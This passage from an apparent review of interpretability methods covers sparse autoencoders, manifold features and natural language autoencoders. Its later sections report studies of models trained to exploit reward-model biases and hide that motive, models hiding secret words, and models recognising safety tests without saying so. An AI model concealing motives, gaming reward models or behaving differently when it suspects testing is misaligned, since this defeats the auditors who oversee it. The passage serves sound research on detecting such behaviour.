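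It is hard to say how common hedging is in language models. When an SAE merges two features, the model may have already merged them, as the toy networks in "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) did when they had too few dimensions. In that case, the SAE would be describing the model correctly.

A latent can have the right direction and still fail to activate when its feature is present. In an artificial setting described by Shi and colleagues, 22 features each had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.90. In a well-trained dictionary, two of those latents never activated when their feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a damaged dictionary. A monitor that relied on such a latent would never detect the feature.

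### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If an SAE finds the model's own features, training it again from different random weights should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed and matched the latents across the resulting dictionaries. They counted a latent as shared if its reading weights and its direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its match's. For an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared 30% of them. For a smaller model and dictionary size, two dictionaries shared 42%, and when nine were compared, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others.

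Many of the unshared latents still had good labels. One, with a label that scored 0.865, was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the other dictionary had nothing similar. A good label is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find the same latent. Older SAEs with an L1 penalty shared a larger fraction of their latents across training runs than TopK SAEs did, and larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction. Paulo and Belrose also learned that the first Gemma Scope used the same seed for every SAE, which may have inflated apparent matches between neighbouring layers.

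Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a latent's direction reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The 75% figure does not contradict the 30%, because this test compared only the directions and used smaller dictionaries, with 16,384 latents.

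The unstable latents mattered much less than the stable ones. Removing many of them barely affected reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for the latents' lower activity by removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. The labels for unstable latents also described simpler things. About 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

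Gerasimov and colleagues argue that these latents come from a shared region of the stream that each run divides up differently. For example, if the data fill a plane evenly, one SAE may learn two axes for it and another may learn the same axes rotated by 30 degrees. The unstable directions from different runs covered similar regions, but those regions effectively spanned about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the overlap only slightly narrows down where the directions lie.

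### What identification requires

Some differences between dictionaries are harmless. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that an SAE's latents can be reordered or rescaled without changing the reconstruction. The theoretical goal is therefore to recover the directions only up to order and scale. Even this requires conditions on the data, the directions and the training method.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate features that always occur together. Suppose snow and ice always appear together in the texts, and always equally strongly. The stream then contains their two directions only as a sum. A single latent along that sum reconstructs it perfectly, and so does any pair of directions that adds up to it. A researcher who suspects that two features have this problem can add texts that mention only one of them.

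Even when features sometimes occur apart, the sparsest description may not recover them. In the absorption example, "animal" often occurs without "dog", but the sparsest exact description still uses "animal" and "dog plus animal" as its two directions. Guaranteeing recovery therefore requires sparse enough features, distinct enough directions, and further assumptions about how features combine, such as independence. According to Shi and colleagues, one analysis found that the best solutions for an SAE match the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. Another proved recovery for a modified SAE, but only by assuming a particular way that activations are generated.

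The training method also has to find the right solution. The loss of an SAE has many local minima, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to these minima. Basis pursuit avoids this difficulty because it is given the directions and only has to find the values, so its guarantees do not carry over to learning a dictionary.

### The part left unexplained

Researchers call the part of a stream vector that an SAE fails to rebuild "dark matter". Shi and colleagues report a fit by Engels and colleagues to open dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. With *D* latents, the unexplained share of the variance is about

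0.186 + 2.708/*D*^0.317

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents, 22% for a million, and 19% for an infinitely large dictionary. The last figure is extrapolated far beyond the sizes anyone tested, but it is close to the 20% that OpenAI's formula implies for GPT-4.

A dictionary's reconstruction error is partly predictable from the stream vector, so it isn't pure noise. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the stream vector explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the squared length of the error. Predicting the error vector itself was harder, with average scores per coordinate between 0.15 and 0.72. Larger dictionaries also failed mostly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

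Some of this structure probably consists of rare features, or of features that single directions describe badly. Some may be spread over too many directions for any sparse description. When Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors, enlarging the dictionary hardly helped, so a similar component in the residual stream would leave an error that a larger dictionary would hardly reduce.

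The model uses at least some of the information that SAE reconstructions leave out. Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE latents and kept the reconstruction error as a separate component. Shi and colleagues report that removing the residual stream's error component severely disrupted the model. An explanation built only from latents can therefore omit part of the computation, and a safety check based only on latents can miss information in the error.

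### Random directions and untrained networks

If a score reflects learned features, it should drop when an SAE cannot learn them. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B under three separate restrictions. The first froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and the second froze the encoder weights at theirs. The third let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or higher.

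| Score | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probe on a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are a serious problem for the scores, but "random" overstates how little the SAEs learned. Most of the close results come from the third restriction, which still lets a direction have a learned part of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is large compared with the cosine similarity of about 0.02 that two random directions typically have in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. With completely fixed directions, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Single-latent probing scores hardly fell even then, perhaps because almost any concept will match some of the 73,728 latents by chance.

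Other tests do detect the restriction. Probes that used five latents lost 3% to 8% of their score. Shi and colleagues also report that a dictionary with fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones on the task about Mary and John, where a few latent edits have to reproduce a known change. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not as a verdict on SAEs.

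*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) randomised the language model instead. The team replaced the weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers of the same average size and spread, then trained SAEs on the resulting streams. In the larger models, labels for these latents scored about as well as labels for latents from the trained model. Scores fell to chance only when each occurrence of a word got a new random embedding.

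A random network's activations still carry the identity of the input word, and a latent that responds to only one word is easy to label. In the trained models, latents responded to a more varied set of words in later layers, but in the random models they did not. Counting the different words that activate a latent therefore reveals a difference between trained and random networks that the label score misses.

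The same control is much more informative when researchers know what to look for. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs trained on a network that had learned chess from lists of moves. The best SAEs scored 0.85 at rebuilding the board from their latents, while those for an untrained network scored 0.01. A linear probe on the trained network scored 0.98, so the SAEs had recovered much, but not all, of what the network had learned about the board.

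### Probes against latents

To fit a probe, a researcher collects texts with and without some property, records the stream vector *x* for each, and usually trains a logistic regression. This gives the probability that the property is present as

*P* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

Training chooses the weights *w* and the number *b* that make the correct labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The researcher then measures accuracy on texts left out of training. An SAE probe works the same way but replaces *x* with the values of one or a few latents.

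In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had listed its two main goals as scaling up SAEs and studying their basic science. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tested whether SAEs could improve the detection of harmful requests, a practical safety task. They hoped that a probe on a few meaningful latents would not pick up accidental patterns in its training data and would therefore work better on unfamiliar prompts.

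The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the test set had 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful test prompts used new jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked only for a task such as copying it in capital letters. Ordinary probes on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

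An ordinary probe on the SAE's complete reconstruction was also significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the dictionary had lost relevant information that choosing more latents could not have restored. If the model represents harmful intent as a mixture of many features, a small set of latents would do badly even with a correct dictionary, but that would not explain the probe's worse performance on the complete reconstruction.

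Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority, partly because of negative results from other groups. They turned to other work, such as comparing models before and after further training and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They did not call SAEs useless, and the team later released *Gemma Scope 2*.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes in four conditions that might favour them: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. SAE probes won on some datasets but did worse than logistic regression on average in all four conditions. Adding them to a set of other methods gave no consistent improvement either. In a separate post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels suggest that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for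 performance on such practical tasks.

SAE latents have done no better at steering. Shi and colleagues report a benchmark of 500 concepts that scored each method from 0 to 2 on whether the model expressed the concept while staying fluent and following instructions. Prompting scored 0.894, adding the average difference in activations between texts with and without the concept scored 0.239, and SAE latents scored 0.165. A later study chose the latents with supervision and came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning baseline, so part of the weakness came from picking the wrong latents.

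Probes show that a property is readable (level 2), but not that the model uses it. They can also rely on shortcuts. In the chess study, a probe scored 0.89 for castling rights even on an untrained network, because castling rights correlate with the move number. A dictionary tested on the same property would also need an untrained network as a control.

### Three replies for SAEs

Defenders of SAEs can reply that detecting a named property is the wrong test, because a probe cannot find something that nobody thought to label. In the title of a 2025 paper cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. SAE latents helped Smith and colleagues discover accidental formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts, such as a final bracket, which the team then removed. However,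 Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could expose similar flaws.

Marks and colleagues provide better evidence, which Shi and colleagues summarise. They trained a classifier to recognise a person's profession from data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. A person read the labels of the 67 latents that mattered most in Pythia-70M and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off 55 random latents had no effect. But the person could guess what to remove because they knew the task. On Gemma 2 2B, the same method reached only 50%, compared with 87% for a simpler classifier based on chosen keywords.

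A second reply is that better training fixes some of the failures. Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduce absorption, and Shi and colleagues report that this was the only design in SAEBench whose absorption did not worsen as dictionaries grew. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs and used the ones that reappeared most often to initialize new SAEs. After brief further training, the new SAEs were more stable than the originals and explained almost as much variance. But a latent can still be stable because every run makes the same mistake.

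The third reply comes from comparing networks. If two networks learn the same features but mix them differently, comparing their neurons will underestimate how similar their features are. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show this in a simple case. If each neuron in one network represents a single feature and each neuron in the other mixes *n* features equally, the best possible correlation between a matched pair is 1/√*n*. For three features it is 0.58, even though both networks represent exactly the same features.

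One test compared pairs of toy networks trained with 64 features from different random starts. The two networks in each pair arranged their shared features quite differently, and almost no neuron had a close match in the other network. SAE latents matched much better than neurons when the networks had 16 or 32 neurons. With 8 neurons, the latents matched less well, probably because the two networks had kept different features. Comparing SAE latents instead of neurons also increased agreement between deep layers of image classifiers, and between these classifiers and recordings of human brain activity.

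This is encouraging because each SAE is trained without data from the other network, so agreement between their latents is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Longon and colleagues also compared against untrained SAEs, to check that the gain did not come merely from using a larger, sparser representation. But they did not test language models, and two SAEs could agree because they share the same error. For example, if both networks represent animals and dogs, both SAEs could learn the same absorbed "dog" latent and match perfectly.

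### A checklist for a single feature

Researchers can test a latent they want to rely on without settling whether the whole dictionary is correct. A latent that fails one of these tests may still be useful for a narrower purpose. For example, one that does not reappear with a new seed can point to something worth examining.

| Test | Result that counts against the feature |
|---|---|
| Write the label first, then check it on new texts, including weak activations | The latent is often silent when the property is present, or active when it is absent |
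| Retrain with new seeds and dictionary sizes | No similar direction appears |
| Repeat the analysis on an untrained network and with restricted directions | The controls do as well |
| Compare with a probe and a simple word list | A surface cue explains the latent's activity equally well |
| Remove the latent, then raise it within its normal range | Behaviour does not change as predicted, or a random direction of the same size has the same effect |
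| Measure behaviours that should stay the same | They change as much as the target |
| Replace the stream vector with the reconstruction, leaving out the error | The behaviour disappears, so it depends on the unexplained part |
| Predict the effect of a new intervention before making it | The prediction is no better than a guess |

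## Reading the stream when single directions do not fit

A latent can pass every test on that checklist and still represent only part of a feature. Suppose a dictionary has accurately labelled latents for 1958, 1959 and 1960. The model may store the year as a position along a curve, with each latent covering a short stretch of it. A single direction holds only one number, which is not enough to represent a colour, which varies in both hue and lightness, or a day of the week, which belongs to a repeating cycle.

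A feature may not fit a single direction if several latents have neighbouring labels and their values rise and fall one after another as some quantity changes. Another sign is that changing one latent does little or makes the output incoherent, while changing several together has the intended effect. Neither sign is proof, since an SAE that has split "dog" into breeds also has a family of related latents. Researchers can then examine the stream vectors directly, usually with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If the vectors for neighbouring values of the quantity lie next to each other along a curve, the latents are probably pieces of one feature.

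### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the first clear case of language models using such a feature, which represents the days of the week. The seven days lie in order around a circle, about 51 degrees apart. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday is at about (−0.22, 0.97).

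A dictionary with one latent per day can rebuild these seven points perfectly. A Monday vector gives a reading of 1 along Monday's direction and 0.62 along each neighbour's, so a threshold between these values leaves only Monday's latent active. But it loses the relation between the days. On the circle, "two days later" is a rotation by 103 degrees, whichever day we start from. With seven unrelated latents, we would need a separate rule for each combination of starting day and shift, which makes 49 rules for shifts of one to seven days.

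Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A place, for example, might split into latitude and longitude, which are roughly independent. The circle does not split in either way, because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other, and no line passes through more than two of the seven days. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers scored how close each set of points came to meeting them.

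To search for irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped an SAE's latents by the similarity of their directions and rebuilt the stream vectors from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three groups showed days, months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the combined score. They found few other examples they could interpret, and they could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

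They then tested whether models use the circle to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. At the day's token, the researchers moved the stream vector to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day.

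This is strong evidence that the plane encodes the day, because the rest of the vector no longer distinguished between days. It is weaker evidence that models add days by rotating. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, about as many as it would by guessing. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) also cites a study by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama used ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

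### A ring or seven separate points

The points between Monday and Tuesday on a circle of weekdays might have meaning too. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" shifted Mistral's vector towards Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" shifted it towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses these intermediate points.

They drew a smooth curve through the average vectors for the seven days of the week and moved the stream along it in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day's vector and quickly between them. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found that the output changed smoothly, but they moved the stream at layer 28 of 32, where it feeds almost directly into the scores for the next word.

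Mentioning a clock time shifted the vector around the circle by at most 6 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the circle's plane, along the difference between "late" and "early", changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore seems to store the time of day somewhere other than in this circle.

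The gaps also stayed mostly empty in ordinary web text. The vectors for any one day were widely scattered, mainly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, the vectors formed seven separate clusters.

Weekdays are discrete, so continuous features such as colour or temperature may behave differently. For weekdays, the result partly restores the case for one direction per day. Seven spokes in a plane are seven overlapping directions, and toy networks with too few dimensions arranged features with circular correlations in much the same way. The separate latents still leave out the order of the days, which a researcher has to recover from the angles between their directions.

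### Tiles on a curved surface

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds, for age, temperature and colour at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Colours, for example, lie on a bowl-shaped surface that reflects both hue and lightness. Moving the stream from one value to the next changed the model's output smoothly, though the weekday results show that a smooth response can depend on the layer.

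An SAE might cut a circle into pieces because doing so can reduce sparsity penalties. Four latents pointing right, up, left and down can rebuild every point on the circle exactly, usually with two active. With 32 evenly spaced latents, only one needs to be active to rebuild any point with an error below a tenth of the radius. This takes eight times as many latents, but at 45 degrees it lowers the L1 penalty from 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 to 1.

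Reaching the same accuracy on a sphere with one active latent takes at least 400 latents, and each extra dimension raises the number. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that giving each latent only one direction leads to this kind of splitting. Since finer tiling keeps reducing the error, a common curved feature could also use up latents that would otherwise represent rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) study such effects in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* by modeling how an SAE allocates its latents.

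Goodfire, the company behind the study by Bhalla and colleagues, distinguishes three ways in which an SAE can cover a manifold:

| | Latents active at a given point | Relation between the latents |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | The same small group everywhere | Active together |
| Shattering | Different ones in each region | Rarely active together |
| Dilution | Many, partly shared between regions | Mixed |

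On artificial data, SAEs went from shattering to compact capture to dilution as the number of active latents rose. To see which of these happens in a language model, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama's layer 19 and rebuilt each manifold from more and more of its best latents. The reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, so no compact group of latents captured it and the SAEs were in the dilution regime. In the manifold for calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that activated on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

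Tiling explains why editing a single latent often fails. If the vector is at Monday and we add Tuesday's direction at full strength without removing Monday's, the result points midway between the two days but lies 1.8 times as far from the centre as either. Training may never have produced a vector there.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling also explains why SAEs trained from different seeds disagree, since each run can tile the same surface differently. But they did not measure how much of the disagreement comes from curved features. Many of the unstable latents in GPT-2 had labels about substrings, which are not obviously continuous quantities.

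If latents are tiles, researchers need to know which ones belong together. Grouping them by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, can fail because tiles on distant parts of a surface may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents are active together, using the Ising model from physics. It gives each pattern of active and inactive latents a probability proportional to

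exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

where *s*ᵢ is 1 if latent *i* is active and −1 if it is not, and the first sum runs over all pairs. The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often latent *i* is active in general. *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if they avoid each other, after allowing for all the others. A strong link of either sign suggests that two latents belong to the same manifold.

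In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, these links clearly separated the groups, while the similarity of directions did not. In a full dictionary, the method also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracked measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the links less clear.

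### Dictionaries made of blocks

Instead of regrouping latents after training, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, changed what a dictionary contains. In their block-sparse featurizer (BSF), each entry is a block of several directions that together span a plane or a slightly larger space. The simplest version works as follows:

1. The encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives each block a short list of numbers, one per direction.
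2. It computes the length of each list, √(*z*₁² + *z*₂² + …).
3. It keeps the *k* blocks with the greatest length and sets all the others to zero.
4. The decoder multiplies the remaining numbers by their directions and adds up the results.

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error. Unlike most SAEs, a BSF has no ReLU, because a point to the left of the centre needs a negative coordinate. A block of two directions is enough to represent a circle, such as the days of the week. The block's two coordinates form a vector whose length is the same for Monday and Thursday and indicates that some day is present. The coordinates also give the position on the circle, which identifies the day. The axes within the plane are arbitrary, so researchers use principal component analysis to read the positions.

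Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial vectors made by adding points from known circles, spheres and other shapes. The BSFs recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. Because the data had exactly the structure that BSFs are designed to find, this shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

They then tested DINOv3, an image model whose true features are unknown. Larger blocks always reconstruct better, so the comparison used the number of bits each method needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Many of those bits identify which entries are active. Choosing 10 of 10,000 blocks takes about 111 bits, whereas choosing 30 of 30,000 separate latents takes about 338. But larger blocks need more numbers per active entry, and the total was lowest with two to four directions per block. Blocks with 16 available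 directions effectively used only about three on average.

InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron, also has a well-known set of neurons that each detect curves at particular angles. A single BSF block covered all the angles. Someone could correctly describe what each neuron detects and still miss that the neurons are parts of a single feature. In Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, moving to different points within one block produced pretzels with different twists and knots.

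These results come only from image models. In the blog post *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun note that pictures are projections of a three-dimensional world, which might explain why visual concepts have two to four dimensions. They expect blocks to be a poor match for language. A block can also combine several one-dimensional features that often occur together, and counting its dimensions would not distinguish it from a block that holds one curved feature.

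### A whole probability distribution in the stream

A feature can also be a set of probabilities. A hidden Markov model has a state that observers cannot see. At each step, it emits a token with probabilities that depend on that state, then may move to another state. The best way to predict the tokens is to keep a probability for every state and update them all after each token. Researchers call these probabilities the belief state.

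For example, suppose there are three states and we start with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the states emit the token "a" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, seeing an "a" changes the belief to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If the machine then stays in the same state with probability 0.8 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.1, the belief becomes (0.52, 0.31, 0.17).

Three probabilities that sum to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. Each possible token moves every point in the triangle, typically squeezing the triangle into a smaller region. Over long texts, these repeated moves can produce a fractal, with smaller copies of a pattern inside larger ones. As Engels and colleagues recount, Shai and colleagues predicted such a fractal in 2024 and found it in a transformer trained on data from a hidden Markov model. A linear map from the residual stream to the triangle recovers the beliefs.

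The three probabilities must sum to one, so they are not independent features, and changing one alone does not give a valid belief. All three are usually above zero, so they are not sparse either, and an SAE's sparsity penalty could push it to tile the triangle with many features, each active in a small region. The code can spread over many coordinates of the stream, as in a hologram, but a linear map can read it without any binding or key.

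The transformer in this experiment was trained on artificial data, and large language models may represent uncertainty differently. On the weekday circle, an even mixture of Monday and Wednesday would lie in Tuesday's direction, at about 62% of the circle's radius. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences that made the day increasingly uncertain. Llama's vectors stayed close to the angle of one of the two days and moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre, so the plane of the circle did not hold a mixture. The model could still keep the full distribution in other dimensions.

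### Describing the whole vector in words

Dictionaries, blocks and triangles all require a guess about the shape of the features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids this guess by having a language model describe the vector in words. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, consists of two modified copies of the model under study.

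The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a stream vector *h* in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only this description and produces a vector *h*′. Both are trained to reduce |*h* − *h*′|², the reconstructor by ordinary gradient descent and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if the reconstructor can rebuild *h* well from it.

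Reducing this error does not guarantee readable text, and some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries of passages written by Claude Opus 4.5, and later penalised the verbaliser for drifting from its starting point. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the vectors, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%.

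In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The team then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. This would have been hard to find with a probe, because nobody would have known to look for the user's supposed native language.

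The reconstructor can also be used to test a description. When Claude was writing a rhyme that would end in "rabbit", the description of an earlier token already mentioned the word. The researchers edited the description to point to "mouse", reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the stream. Claude then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. However, the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have made that word more likely. In a second test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and Claude gave more odd numbers. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, though the behaviour was fragile and did not reproduce on Anthropic's public service.

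### Finding a hidden motive

The team tested NLAs on a safety task using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The researchers had trained it on fictional research about 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to discover both the odd habits and the motive behind them.

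According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data found the motive in only 12% to 15% of runs. Auditors without an NLA found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs, for example, had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the fictional research. It might have recognised a typical chocolate recipe and produced the rest, including the motive, from its weights rather than from the vector. However, NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, although they presumably started with the same knowledge, so what they wrote depended at least partly on the vector. The source of a correct clue may not matter to an auditor, but it matters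 if we want to know what the stream stores.

### Noticing tests without saying so

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions of 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, and flagged a transcript if any description indicated that the model thought it was being tested. In a test of destructive actions during coding, they flagged 16% of transcripts, although Claude never voiced any suspicion. They flagged 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

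Nobody can observe directly whether the model believed it was in a test, so the team checked whether the measure moved as expected. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations. This is fairly weak evidence, because a verbaliser that responded only to the style of test questions would give the same result. For a better check, they kept the prompts fixed and added a direction for "this is a test" to the stream. The measure rose in all six evaluations they tried, and fell when they subtracted the direction.

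The percentages are useful for comparing evaluations but don't show how strongly the model believed anything. The method can also miss clear cases. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which Claude wrote down its suspicions, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant passage.

NLAs have since become a common tool for auditing models before release, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, they helped researchers find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned.

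### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the text did not mention. Researchers can easily catch such errors by reading the passage, but they have no similar way to check a statement about the model's internal reasoning. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

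Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they then test with other methods.

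The training objective permits false descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the vector. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "Spanish" for French text and "French" for Spanish text. If the reconstructor learned the same swap, the reconstruction error would not change.

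Starting from honest summaries makes such a swap unlikely, but the checks for hidden codes would not catch it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and reconstruction barely got worse. This is good evidence against secret messages in the wording, but a consistent error in meaning would survive all of these changes.

A similar system by Chalnev shows the difference between identifying a vector and describing it. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its descriptions picked out the right vector from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same vectors. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applies a stricter standard, requiring each claim to be true of the vector and grounded in it.

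We can check this more easily when we know what a model is hiding. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and gave the difference to an NLA. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. This is encouraging, though a single word is much simpler than a motive.

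### Whether a description disentangles anything

A description splits a vector into claims that a person can read one at a time, but those claims do not correspond to known parts of the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given statement, or rule out that the verbaliser inferred something that was not in the activation. With a probe or an SAE latent, each reading at least comes from a specified calculation.

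Editing a description partly closes this gap. Researchers can change one claim and rebuild the vector to get a direction for that claim, which they can test like any other direction. However, the reconstructor is a nonlinear network, so the same edit may give a different direction in a different description. The text also leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

An NLA therefore mostly avoids the disentangling question, but it may be enough for an auditor who needs a lead. It can find information that no single direction carries, without labels or a list of suspected properties. It is too slow for constant monitoring because each vector takes hundreds of tokens to describe, and the team considers it impractical to describe every token in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. It also can't show how the model arranges or uses what it stores. If a description correctly mentioned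 Tuesday, we would still need experiments like those on the weekday circle to learn whether the model treats Tuesday as a point on a ring or as one of seven separate states.

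## Disentangling the computation instead of the stored vector

Sparse dictionaries, blocks and written descriptions all show what a vector holds, but not what the next layer does with it. Suppose the stream contains the features "first name is Michael" and "surname is Jordan". The next layer might raise the score of "basketball" only when both are present, or it might do so when either one is. These two rules differ only in the layer's weights, so we couldn't tell which one the model follows even from a complete list of the stored features.

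To find the rule, researchers have to separate the computation as well as the vector, and the computation may be mixed in the same way. A layer may compute more functions than it has neurons, with each neuron contributing to many of them. This is called computation in superposition.

### Many ANDs from few neurons

The logical AND of two features is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. If each feature has the value 0 or 1, one neuron can compute it as ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so this method needs 499,500 neurons to compute every AND.

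Storing the answers is much easier than computing them, which the layer has to do first. If exactly two features are active, only one of the 499,500 ANDs is 1, and by Vompa's formula about 150 dimensions are enough to record which one.

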